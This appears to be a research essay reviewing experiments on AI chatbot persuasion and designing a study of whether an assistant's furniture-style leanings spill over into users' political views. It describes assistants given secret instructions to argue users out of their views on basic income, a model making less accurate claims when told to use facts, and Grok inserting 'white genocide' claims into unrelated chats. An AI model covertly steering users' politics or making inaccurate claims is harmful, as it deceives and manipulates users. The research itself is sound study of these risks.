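The researchers also randomly varied the models' instructions among eight approaches, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the experiments' conditions.

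The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims was not randomly assigned, so some other feature of fact-filled replies may explain part of their persuasive effect.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. For a policy letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, a campaign video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Telling the models to use facts roughly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect across the issues tested, from 20 points to 11, but made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive.

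If facts do much of the work, repeating a recommendation for a lamp won't have a similar effect on anyone's view of prisons.

### How much survives a month

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Lin and colleagues studied conversations about the candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for a candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month.

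The initial effect can be much larger elsewhere. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots tested by Lin and colleagues moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10 points. The chatbots were far less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using facts.

Suppose an effect fades at a steady rate and 40% of it remains after 30 days. About 97% then remains from one day to the next. Under the formula, the combined effect of repeated exposures would level off at 1.7 times the effect of one exposure if they were monthly, about 5 times if weekly, and about 33 times if daily. An influence of 0.003 SD, far too small to notice in an ordinary experiment, could grow to 0.10 SD in someone exposed to it every day.

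This calculation assumes that the effect fades steadily, which two measurements a month apart can't show. Much of it might disappear overnight while the rest lasts for years, in which case the effects of daily exposure would add up quite differently. People may also remember nine minutes of argument better than one passing remark. The shift towards personal values that Rahman and colleagues measured had nearly vanished within minutes. If 1% of such a shift survived until the next day's conversation, daily use would bring the total to only 1.01 times the effect of one day.

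### Eight weeks of passing mentions

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those insertions were blatant, but a company could instruct its assistant to bring up political arguments only where they seemed natural. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether this subtler approach would change people's minds over time.

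The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. After everyone had spent four weeks getting used to the new assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

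For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income. It was to raise the idea briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary version throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

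Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the issue to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians seldom talk about it, so many people have no settled opinion of it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about money and work. In a separate, earlier test, the two models behind the assistant changed opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly.

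Even so, after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and placed suggested questions about economics and money on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention, and the average across the whole group was about two per person.

| | Eight weeks of passing mentions | One openly persuasive conversation |
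|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.069 SD, and it was statistically significant only in the planned one-sided test for an effect in the expected direction. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because people gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas many in the covert group had last seen a mention days or weeks before.

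Rarity explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that the covert effect among people the assistant argued with was about 0.068 SD, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A sentence or two slipped into advice about a budget is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

### Signs of fading

Participants also answered one question about basic income each week. The differences between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and showed no sign of growing. If effects had been accumulating strongly, the differences should have been larger in later weeks, especially after the changes to the home page made mentions more common.

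But each person saw too few mentions for the effects to add up to much. If someone saw two mentions a month apart and 40% of the first effect remained, the total would be only 1.4 times the effect of a single mention. The experiment is good evidence about what a restrained covert campaign achieves in eight weeks of fairly ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what hundreds of exposures would do.

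Another comparison suggests that the effect of each mention faded quickly. The covert instruction shifted opinions by 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income within a day of the final survey, by 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous week, and by 0.034 SD among everyone. Velez and colleagues caution that what people chose to talk about determined which group they were in, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

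The researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings that person would offer. The third with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 conversations in which the assistant argued its side, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. The effect on their opinions was no larger than in the lowest third, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the covert effect, so it remains unclear whether more exposure would strengthen the effect.

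A smaller test shows the decay more clearly. During the first month, Velez and colleagues randomly set the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, then paid people to discuss social media with it. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 SD, and three weeks later the effect was still 0.101 SD. Over the following five weeks it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD. After about nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD, which could be due to chance.

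These figures fit the formula rather well. If 60% of an effect survives three weeks, about 84% survives each week, and the predicted effect after nine weeks is

$$0.168 \times 0.6^3 = 0.036 \text{ SD}$$

The formula also implies that a similar conversation every week would eventually shift opinions by more than 1 SD. That is hard to believe, because by the fifth conversation the person would have heard most of the arguments, and each repetition would presumably add less. So the assumption that people forget a fixed share may be more accurate than the assumption that every conversation has the same effect.

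One question in this test comes close to measuring spillover. The assistant's instructions concerned mental health, but this question was about whether children under 16 should be banned from social media. Support for a ban was 0.045 SD lower among people who had used the favourable version. Agreement that too much social media harms young people fell about four times as much. The difference in support for a ban could easily be due to chance, and some conversations may have discussed a ban directly.

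### How users reacted

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary assistant to say their assistant felt biased (0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). But during the eight weeks, they sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant about as much.

Velez and colleagues argue that if a company's chatbot raised politics more often or more forcefully, it would have a larger effect, but more users would notice and some might leave. After the openly persuasive conversation, participants were much more likely (by 1.55 SD) to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The consent form had told them that they might see persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

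An influence on taste might not face this trade-off. Few people would object to an assistant that keeps suggesting pale wood, and most of the shoppers steered towards sponsored books didn't notice any bias. If liking pale wood did affect a user's politics, both the user and the company might fail to realise there was anything to object to.

In the eight-week experiment, the assistant brought up a political issue and argued about it. The small result therefore limits how much we should expect from covert political arguments of this kind, but it isn't direct evidence about an assistant that changes people's tastes without discussing politics.

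The weekly surveys also asked about policies other than basic income, but Velez and colleagues do not report effects on them. The one broader outcome they report, a seven-question measure of attitudes to AI, was 0.052 SD higher in the covert group, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing the answers on other policies would test for spillover between political topics but have little chance of finding any. Even if 18% of the shift on basic income spread to another policy, as happened between conspiracy beliefs, the effect would be only 0.006 SD.

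### How often politics comes up

Most people seldom bring up politics with an AI assistant. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of Americans' conversations with its assistant, Claude, in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75% of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

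On the researchers' own assistant, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The participants were paid to use the assistant and were more politically engaged than the average voter, so most users may give an assistant even fewer chances to influence their views.

An assistant can give advice on everyday matters much more often than it can bring up politics. The covert group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them. An assistant with a consistent preference for short sentences, plain design or a certain tone could express it in most of the others. If each of those conversations had a tiny effect on a person's politics, together they could matter more than a few political remarks.

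It is far from certain that small influences add up. Suppose an assistant's style could influence someone in 60 everyday conversations over eight weeks, while two other conversations each contained a political remark that shifted the person's politics by 0.03 standard deviations (SD). If the effects didn't fade, the two remarks would produce a total shift of 0.06 SD. The 60 everyday conversations would match that only if each shifted the person's politics by 0.001 SD, always in the same direction. No experiment has shown an effect that small, and an experiment of ordinary size couldn't rule it out.

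### When repetition stops adding

The woman can only come to like pale wood so much. Suppose that months of recommendations raise her liking by 0.40 SD, after which further praise makes no difference. If 5% of that change spreads to her view of prison sentences, that view shifts by 0.02 SD at most. Another hundred conversations about furniture won't shift it further, because her taste has stopped changing.

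Spillover could grow beyond that point if the assistant changed many different tastes. Twenty changes, each worth 0.02 SD, would add up to 0.40 SD if they all moved her politics the same way, but there is no obvious reason why they should. Her new furniture might make her slightly more sympathetic to a policy, and her new recipes slightly less. The more varied the advice, the more likely such effects are to cancel out, unless all of it has something in common.

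The assistant's reasons might be consistent in this way. If it justified tables, recipes and emails by how much time they would save her, it would be repeating one value across many subjects. That value seems more likely to add up than any single taste, as long as the effect doesn't fade before the next conversation.

Trust can also build up with use, but it doesn't affect the woman's politics until the assistant says something political. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

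An assistant's leanings may not last long enough for their effects to add up, either. Companies replace their models frequently, and a new one may write or recommend differently. "Delve" became less common in podcasts after newer models used it less. A preference for pale wood might also be replaced before it much affected anyone's other views.

### Years of entertainment television

Experiments with assistants have lasted weeks at most, but people have watched television for decades. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) examined whether years of watching apparently non-political programmes affected how Italians voted. They studied Mediaset, the commercial network owned by Silvio Berlusconi, who became prime minister in 1994.

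In 1985 about half of Italy's population could receive a good Mediaset signal, and by 1990 almost everyone could. In those years Mediaset showed mostly soap operas, action series, cartoons, sport and light entertainment, while the public broadcaster gave much more time to news and educational programmes. Mediaset didn't introduce news until 1991, and Berlusconi didn't form his party, Forza Italia, until the end of 1993. Places that received the channels early therefore had a few extra years of entertainment but no extra Mediaset news.

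Simply comparing those places with the rest could be misleading, because early reception might have been more common in richer or more urban areas. In a 2017 working version, Durante and colleagues therefore calculated how strong the signal was in each municipality and how strong it would have been without hills in the way. They then compared municipalities within the same small area that would have received similar signals without hills, but where the terrain blocked more of the signal in some than in others. These remaining differences in signal strength were unrelated to how the municipalities had voted in the past.

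Municipalities with early access to Silvio Berlusconi's television channels gave his party, Forza Italia, about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994. The difference persisted through five elections, until 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the same places gave more support to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. This suggests that the effect went beyond fondness for Berlusconi himself.

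The effect was much larger, close to 10 points, among people who had first received the channels before the age of 10 or at 55 or over, the age groups that also watched the most television. On the face of it, a trivial influence seems to have added up to a political one, and the study's design provides fairly convincing evidence that the effect was causal.

However, the likely explanations have little to do with taste. People exposed to entertainment TV as children later did worse on numeracy and literacy tests. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to take part in voluntary associations. Berlusconi's party was especially popular with less educated and less politically engaged voters, and he used simpler language than other party leaders. Durante and colleagues conclude that this early exposure left people more open to populist appeals.

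Mediaset seems to have influenced older viewers differently. They grew attached to the network, and when it introduced news programmes, which strongly favoured Berlusconi, they were more likely to watch them. Entertainment may therefore have affected their votes by leading them to a source of political content, just as good recipes might lead the woman to ask the assistant about prisons.

Angelucci and De Sio (2023) offer another explanation in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*. They argue that the network left a cultural legacy, and that people concerned about media diversity should consider the values and worldviews in entertainment as well as in the news. If they are right, the programmes may have changed votes by portraying certain things as normal or admirable. That would be more like the influence of the reasons an assistant repeats than of its preference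 for tables.

### Stories of getting rich

Entertainment can also imply a political claim without stating it. Kim argues in *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility* that television helps explain why many Americans remain confident that people can rise from poverty, despite evidence that this has become harder. Programmes such as *American Idol* and *Shark Tank* repeatedly show ordinary people succeeding through talent and effort.

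Kim used audience figures and content analysis to show how common such stories had become, then ran surveys and experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Let's just simulate economic mobility on TV* (2018) quotes an early summary of the results. In three national surveys, people who watched more of these programmes believed more strongly in the American Dream. Among heavy viewers, the difference was as large as the one associated with having immigrant parents. Online and lab-in-the-field experiments indicated that watching the programmes caused some of this belief, with larger effects among Republicans.

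The surveys alone couldn't establish this, because people who already believe that hard work leads to success may enjoy shows in which it does. The experiments solve that problem, but some of the difference between heavy and light viewers may still reflect who chooses to watch.

Kim's later book argues that these programmes make people more tolerant of inequality and less supportive of redistribution, according to Columbia News' *Proposing a False Narrative of the American Dream*. That would be a second step, from a belief about how the economy works to a view about what the government should do. Coppock and Green's experiment with graphs of income inequality suggests that the link between the two can be weak.

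An assistant could have a similar influence if it kept telling stories of this kind. For example, it might illustrate its career advice with people who succeeded through hard work, and seldom mention luck or family money. Over several years, a user might come to think that effort is usually rewarded. But unlike a liking for pale wood, these stories would imply a belief about society, even in a conversation about how to ask for a pay rise.

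### From broadcasts to conversations

Television exposure is also very different from using an assistant. Heavy viewers could spend hours each day watching programmes somebody else had chosen, while the woman may spend only a few minutes with her assistant, usually on a task she has set. For the Italian children, entertainment television often replaced more educational television, whereas if an assistant gives the woman a recipe in half a minute, she may spend the time she saves reading the news.

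Some uses of assistants might still have comparable effects. A child who lets an assistant do all his writing could end up with weaker literacy, as children who watched a lot of Mediaset did. There is some evidence that people give up on problems sooner after an assistant has been giving them answers. If that harmed a child's education, it could affect his politics decades later, regardless of how the assistant had influenced his tastes.

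Television also gave large audiences the same programmes, so even a small effect could move many votes in one direction. An assistant replies to each user separately, and may recommend pale wood to one and velvet to another. Its influence would resemble a broadcast only where it gives nearly everyone the same advice. Some of its habits seem that uniform, such as favouring certain words or raising the same considerations about a dilemma. Those habits are more likely to have a political effect across a whole population than decorating advice adapted to each user.

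## Designing an experiment that could detect spillover

An experiment lasting about four months could test the whole sequence from an AI assistant's advice on a trivial matter to its users' political views. Participants would answer a first survey, spend two weeks getting used to a new assistant, then use it for eight weeks while it favoured one style of furniture in its advice. They would answer more surveys at the end of the eight weeks and six weeks after that. The study is hard to design because any effect on political views is likely to be very small, and nobody knows which direction it would shift them.

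### Three versions of one assistant

The experiment would randomly assign each participant to one of two versions of an AI assistant. The first would recommend pale wood and plain shapes whenever someone asks for help decorating a room, and describe them a little more warmly than the alternatives. The second would use the same language model but recommend a mixture of styles. Both groups would get equally friendly and useful help, so any difference between them should come from the first version's bias toward one style.

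A third group would also use the mixed version, but in the last week the assistant would openly argue for either longer or shorter prison sentences, chosen at random. This group is a positive control, meaning the researchers already expect an effect. If its members' answers about prisons didn't change, the survey would be too crude to detect political change, and finding none in the first group would mean little. Leaving a few days between the open conversation and the survey would make the comparison with gradual influence fairer than it was in Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment.

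People may rarely ask an assistant about furniture, just as many people in that experiment never came across basic income. So the researchers should pay all participants to furnish one room of an imaginary flat each week with the assistant's help. Participants would be using the assistant less naturally, but a first experiment should give its influence a good chance to have an effect.

The first two versions should, as far as possible, differ only in their leaning. Velez and colleagues tried to make their assistant raise basic income equally often whether it argued for or against it. With the first draft of its instructions, the assistant raised the topic in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for it and 2 of 40 when arguing against. After they revised the instructions, the figures in 100 new test conversations were 30% and 23%. But in the first week of real use, 29% of participants with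 the favourable version came across the topic, compared with 16% of those with the critical one. So tests before launch can miss differences that appear in real use.

### Keeping politics out of the advice

The reasons an assistant gives for recommending a table could affect a person's politics even if she never comes to like it. The instructions should therefore limit both versions to reasons about appearance and fit, such as whether the table matches the colour of the floor or suits the size of the room.

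Before launch, the researchers would run several hundred realistic requests through both versions. Readers who didn't know which version had written a reply would mark anything moral or political. During the study, a second language model would check each reply for such content before the participant saw it and request a new reply if it found any. Velez and colleagues similarly used a model to remove closing paragraphs that brought up basic income unnaturally.

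Automatic checks miss some political remarks, so people should also read a large random sample of replies. If they read 300 and find nothing political, the true rate could still be about 1%. A participant who received 80 replies would then have a 55% chance of seeing at least one political remark. If they read 3,000 and find nothing, the rate is probably below 0.1%, and that chance falls to about 8%.

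A few leaks would barely affect the result. The passing arguments in Velez and colleagues' experiment shifted the people who received them by about 0.068 SD. If 5% of the leaning group accidentally saw equally persuasive arguments, all on the same side, the group's average would shift by only about 0.003 SD. If half the group saw them, the average would shift by 0.034 SD, about as much as the spillover the study is designed to detect.

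Some participants will bring up politics themselves. Both versions should answer them in the same even-handed way, and the researchers should keep these people in the analysis. The leaning might have affected who raised the subject, so leaving out those who did could make the groups differ.

The two versions might also differ in warmth or length. To check, the researchers could blank out every word about furniture and style and train a classifier to predict which version wrote the remaining text. If it did much better than chance, something besides the leaning would differ between the groups.

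### What to ask

The surveys would start with the taste the assistant addressed and extend to opinions that have less and less to do with it.

| Outcome | What participants would rate |
|---|---|
| Targeted taste | Photographs of pale and dark tables they haven't seen before |
| Similar tastes | Plain crockery, uncluttered websites |
| Self-description | How well words such as "practical" and "kind" describe them |
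| Value priorities | How much they resemble people who value success, tradition and so on |
| Policy views | A ban on billboards, a luxury tax, unemployment benefits, prison sentences |
| A measure that should not move | Photographs of different breeds of dog |

Participants would rate the tables without the assistant's help. The policy questions should come before the furniture questions, because someone who has just rated twelve tables might guess the purpose of a question about billboards.

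The dog ratings are a check for errors, since advice about tables shouldn't affect how much anyone likes spaniels. If the leaning group rated all the dogs more highly, its members might be in a better mood, or the people who disliked the assistant might have dropped out. Either could produce a political difference unrelated to taste.

People who remember their earlier answers may repeat them, so researchers need parallel forms, which are sets of different questions that measure the same thing. Rahman and colleagues tested their three forms of the values questionnaire on 100 people before the main study. Scores on each form correlated closely with scores on the full questionnaire (0.88 to 0.97). But average scores differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as large as the effects they later found.

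The usual standards for parallel forms are also too loose for this experiment. *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions* treats four versions of a test as parallel because their response times differed by less than 0.6 SD, a limit about 17 times the political effect that the experiment has to detect. The experiment can solve this by varying the order of the forms, so that each group answers each form equally often at each point in the study. Any difference between forms then affects all the groups equally.

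### When to ask

Participants would answer one form before the eight weeks begin and a second right after the last furnishing task. They would then do an unrelated task without the assistant, such as describing a photograph, and answer a third form. If an effect appeared on the second form but not on the third, it would be only momentary.

The last survey would come six weeks later and look like an ordinary opinion poll, from a different sender and with no mention of the assistant. If people were giving answers they thought the researchers wanted, hiding the link to the study should reduce the effect. The survey could reuse the first form, which participants would have seen about four months earlier.

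The researchers should commit to this survey whatever the earlier results show. Velez and colleagues had planned to repeat their final survey four weeks later, but cancelled the repeat because the covert effect was so small. That saved money, but left them unable to measure how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. A later survey could also pick up a delayed effect.

The researchers also shouldn't check the political results every week and stop when they look convincing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies with no real effect in which researchers looked at the data 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below the usual 5% threshold gave a false positive in 37.6% of the studies. The researchers can safely check how often the assistant recommends pale wood, because that doesn't reveal the political results.

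### The direction problem

Researchers know which way opinion should move if an assistant argues successfully for a basic income, but if an assistant encourages a taste for pale wood, any political effect has no obvious direction. One person may associate pale wood with thrift and grow warier of public spending, while another may associate it with Scandinavia and grow more supportive of a welfare state. If equal numbers shift each way by the same amount, the average doesn't change, even though the assistant has affected everyone's politics.

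One remedy is to predict the direction beforehand. The researchers would ask a separate sample about furniture and policies, and record which opinions go with a liking for plain design. They would then combine the policy answers into a single score:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k Y_{ik}$$

*Y* is person *i*'s standardised answer on policy *k*, and *K* is the number of policies. The sign *s* is +1 if people who like plain design tend to support the policy and −1 if they tend to oppose it. A shift in the predicted direction therefore always raises the score. Because the answers are combined, the researchers need only one main test.

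Sorting can produce correlations between tastes and political views, so these correlations may not predict how views move when a taste changes. Suppose the leaning shifts opinion on each of four policies by 0.04 SD, and the score averages the four after coding each in its predicted direction. If all four predictions are right, the score rises by 0.04 SD. If one is wrong it rises by 0.02, and if two are wrong it doesn't change.

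A more personal version would ask participants, months before the experiment and among many other questions, what sort of people they associate with different kinds of home. The researchers could then predict which way each person's views would shift. This might work better, because spillover depends on the connections a person makes. But many people will have no associations of this kind, and asking about them could create some.

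Another remedy is to measure the spread of opinions as well as the average. If half of the leaning group shifts by 0.2 SD one way and half by 0.2 SD the other, the average doesn't change, but the group's standard deviation rises from 1 to about 1.02. Detecting a change that small would take about 19,600 people in each group. If everyone shifted by 0.2 SD in the same direction, about 390 people in each group would be enough.

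Comparing how much each person's answers have changed since the first survey is much more efficient, because it removes most of the differences between people that existed beforehand. If people's first and later answers correlate at 0.8, about 3,100 people per group would be enough to detect the same opposing shifts. Detecting opposing shifts of 0.036 SD, however, would take about three million per group. Tests of spread can therefore reveal hidden shifts only if they are large. Careless answering also increases spread, so the researchers should check whether the dog ratings have become more scattered too.

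An assistant that gives everyone the same advice might instead make people more alike. Rahman and colleagues tested for this by measuring how far each person's set of answers was from the average of everyone else in the group:

$$d_i = \lVert \mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{(-i)} \rVert$$

Here **x** is the person's set of answers, and the average excludes that person so that their own answers don't pull the average towards them. A fall in the typical distance means the group has become more alike. Because each person's distance depends on everyone else's answers, the researchers also shuffled the group labels many times and recalculated the distances to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

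Testing for change in so many ways makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. The Holm correction keeps that chance below 5% by applying the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each p-value after it. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Coppock and Green found 39 significant effects on the topics their opinion pieces discussed, and 35 remained significant after this second correction.

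The main test should use the signed score, since it has the best chance of detecting a small effect. Tests of spread and of individual policies would come second, with a Holm correction. The researchers should publish the signs and this order before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could choose signs that make almost any pattern look like spillover.

### Estimating the transfer ratio

The basic result is the effect of assignment, the difference between the two groups' average answers:

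$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{Y}_{\text{leaning}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{mixed}}$$

This comparison includes everyone who answers, even people who ignored the assistant's advice. Comparing only those who took it would mix the effect of the advice with whatever made them willing to accept it. Adjusting for each person's answers in the first survey can make the estimate more precise.

They would calculate one effect for the taste, *τ*₁, and one for the policy score, *τ*₂. The transfer ratio is then *τ*₂/*τ*₁.

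Its confidence interval needs some care, because both numbers are uncertain. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains a method due to Fieller, which considers every possible ratio *ρ* and keeps those that fit the data. The 95% interval contains each value for which

$$\frac{|\hat{\tau}_2-\rho\hat{\tau}_1|}{\sqrt{v_2-2\rho c+\rho^2v_1}}\le 1.96$$

The squared standard errors *v*₁ and *v*₂ measure the uncertainty in the two effects. The covariance *c* is included because both effects are estimated from the same people.

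Suppose the leaning raises liking for plain furniture by 0.36 SD and the policy score by 0.036 SD, each with a standard error of 0.0128. The effect on the policy score is then 10% of the effect on furniture taste. If the covariance between the two estimates is zero, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 3% to 17%.

If the taste rises by only 0.02 SD, with the same standard error, the true change could be zero. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that the interval then has no limits, though it may leave out a few values. This is the right result when the researchers can't tell whether there was any change to spread.

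The delta method, a common shortcut, always gives a finite confidence interval for the ratio. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows in simulations that such intervals can miss the true ratio far too often when the denominator is close to zero. Franz adds that publishing the ratio only when its interval is finite makes the stated confidence level misleading. The researchers should therefore promise to report the ratio whether or not its interval is finite, alongside the two separate effects.

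### When taste isn't the only route

A ratio of 10% would not mean that a change in taste causes a political change one-tenth as large. The leaning might also affect politics by other routes, such as trust or self-image. If *γ* is the effect of taste on politics and *δ* is everything that bypasses taste, then

$$\tau_2 = \gamma\tau_1+\delta \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\tau_2}{\tau_1}=\gamma+\frac{\delta}{\tau_1}$$

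Suppose the policy score rises by 0.036 SD, but 0.030 SD of that comes from the pleasure of having a tidy imaginary flat. The ratio of the policy change to the taste change is still 10%, although taste accounts for only 0.006 SD of the rise, or 1.7% of the change in taste. When the change in taste is modest, a small effect from another cause can look like substantial spillover.

The ratio measures the effect of taste only if *δ* is zero, an assumption called an exclusion restriction. Velez and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they divided their covert effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who received an argument. Their assumption was fairly safe, since an instruction to argue for something can hardly persuade someone who never sees the argument. It is much less safe to assume that eight weeks of decorating advice can affect a person only through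 her taste.

Measuring trust and self-image and then adjusting for them would have the same weakness as Lyu and colleagues' mediation analysis. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* recommends relying on experimental design instead. For example, the researchers could add one group whose assistant shows mostly pale furniture but describes every style equally warmly, and another that gets the warm descriptions without being shown more pale furniture. If the political effect appeared only in groups whose taste changed, taste would be a more likely explanation.

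### What a null result could establish

If the two groups' policy scores don't differ significantly, the effect might be absent, or the study might have been too small to find it. An equivalence test can separate these possibilities. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) explains that researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a positive effect at least that large and the other to rule out a negative one.

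Suppose the researchers choose 0.036 SD as the smallest effect they care about, and the study finds a difference of 0.005 SD with a standard error of 0.0128. The 90% interval runs from −0.016 to 0.026 SD. Because this interval lies between −0.036 and 0.036, they can conclude that the average effect is smaller than the one they chose. They use a 90% interval because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

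They still couldn't say that the effect is exactly zero, which Patra and Jha stress is a different claim. If the taste had risen by 0.36 SD, a political effect of 0.026 SD would mean a transfer ratio of about 7%, so spillover of that size would remain possible.

The researchers must choose the limit before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always find one wide enough to pass. When no natural limit exists, they can report the narrowest one their data would support, which is 0.026 SD in this example. *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound* (2019) calls this figure the B-value and works out how it varies by chance.

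An equivalence test on the policy score checks only the average shift in the predicted direction. It would miss opposite shifts that cancel out, as when half of the participants become more favourable to a policy and half less. The researchers would need to use the tests of the spread of scores to rule out large shifts of this kind, and acknowledge that small ones remain possible.

### How many people it would take

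The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the expected effect. If *δ* now stands for that effect in standard deviations, and *r* for the correlation between a person's first and later answers, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1-r^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Suppose the leaning changes the taste by 0.36 SD, as much as one open conversation changed opinions on basic income. If a tenth of that spreads to politics, the effect is 0.036 SD. Without a first survey, the study would need

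$$n=\frac{2(2.80)^2}{0.036^2}\approx 12{,}100$$

people in each group. If the first answers correlate with the later ones at 0.8, the number falls to about 4,400. The table shows how quickly it grows as the transfer ratio shrinks.

| Transfer ratio | Political effect | People per group, no first survey | People per group, with first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.065 SD | 3,700 | 1,300 |
| 10% | 0.036 SD | 12,100 | 4,400 |
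| 5% | 0.018 SD | 48,400 | 17,400 |
| 2% | 0.007 SD | 302,000 | 109,000 |

The top row uses roughly the ratio found between conspiracy beliefs. The newspaper experiment suggests that even the ratio in the bottom row might be too high for unrelated topics. If the taste changed by only 0.18 SD, every number in the table would be four times as large.

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for a score made up of several questions. Rahman and colleagues' forms correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, although their participants answered them in one sitting. Answers to a single policy question given several months apart would probably correlate less.

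Asking the questions beforehand may also slightly weaken the effect. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated six experiments in three samples totaling 13,163 people, and varied whether participants answered the question once or twice. The effect was smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons when they answered twice, typically by about a fifth. Shrinking 0.036 SD by a fifth would raise the required number of participants from about 4,400 to 6,800, which is still far below 12,100.

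Existing experiments with assistants are mostly too small. Rahman and colleagues had 50 people in each group, and the bookshop experiment had about 400. Velez and colleagues compared 2,566 people in total and could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 SD. It helped that they had asked about basic income up to six times beforehand, which roughly halved the uncertainty of their estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people, but only for single conversations.

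About 81% of the participants in the eight-week experiment answered its final survey. At that rate, the researchers would need to start with roughly 5,400 people in each of the two main groups. The positive control could be much smaller. About 120 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.36 SD, so 500 would be more than enough.

Recruitment would be a serious obstacle. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and recruited 3,160 participants. At the same rate, filling the two main groups would take about 17 million invitations. A company that already runs an assistant could find participants far more easily, but it would have a stake in the result.

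Researchers could make spillover easier to detect by dividing the leaning group in two, giving half an assistant that favours pale, plain furniture and half one that favours dark, ornate furniture. If the assistants shifted taste in opposite directions, each by 0.36 SD, the gap between the halves would be 0.72 SD. At the same transfer ratio, the political gap would double to 0.072 SD, and each group would need only a quarter as many people. The researchers would still need the mixed version to find out which leaning had the effect.

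Before the full experiment, researchers should run a pilot with about 250 people per group to check that the assistant changes the targeted taste and that the change lasts. If either check fails, recruiting thousands more participants would waste money.

### Guesses about the purpose

Participants who work out what the researchers expect may try to help confirm it. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from recent evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the problem is limited and good design normally addresses it. Mummolo and Peterson (2018) argue in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* that online survey experiments are also fairly resistant to it. But when the expected effect is only 0.036 SD, even a slight wish to please could produce an effect of that size.

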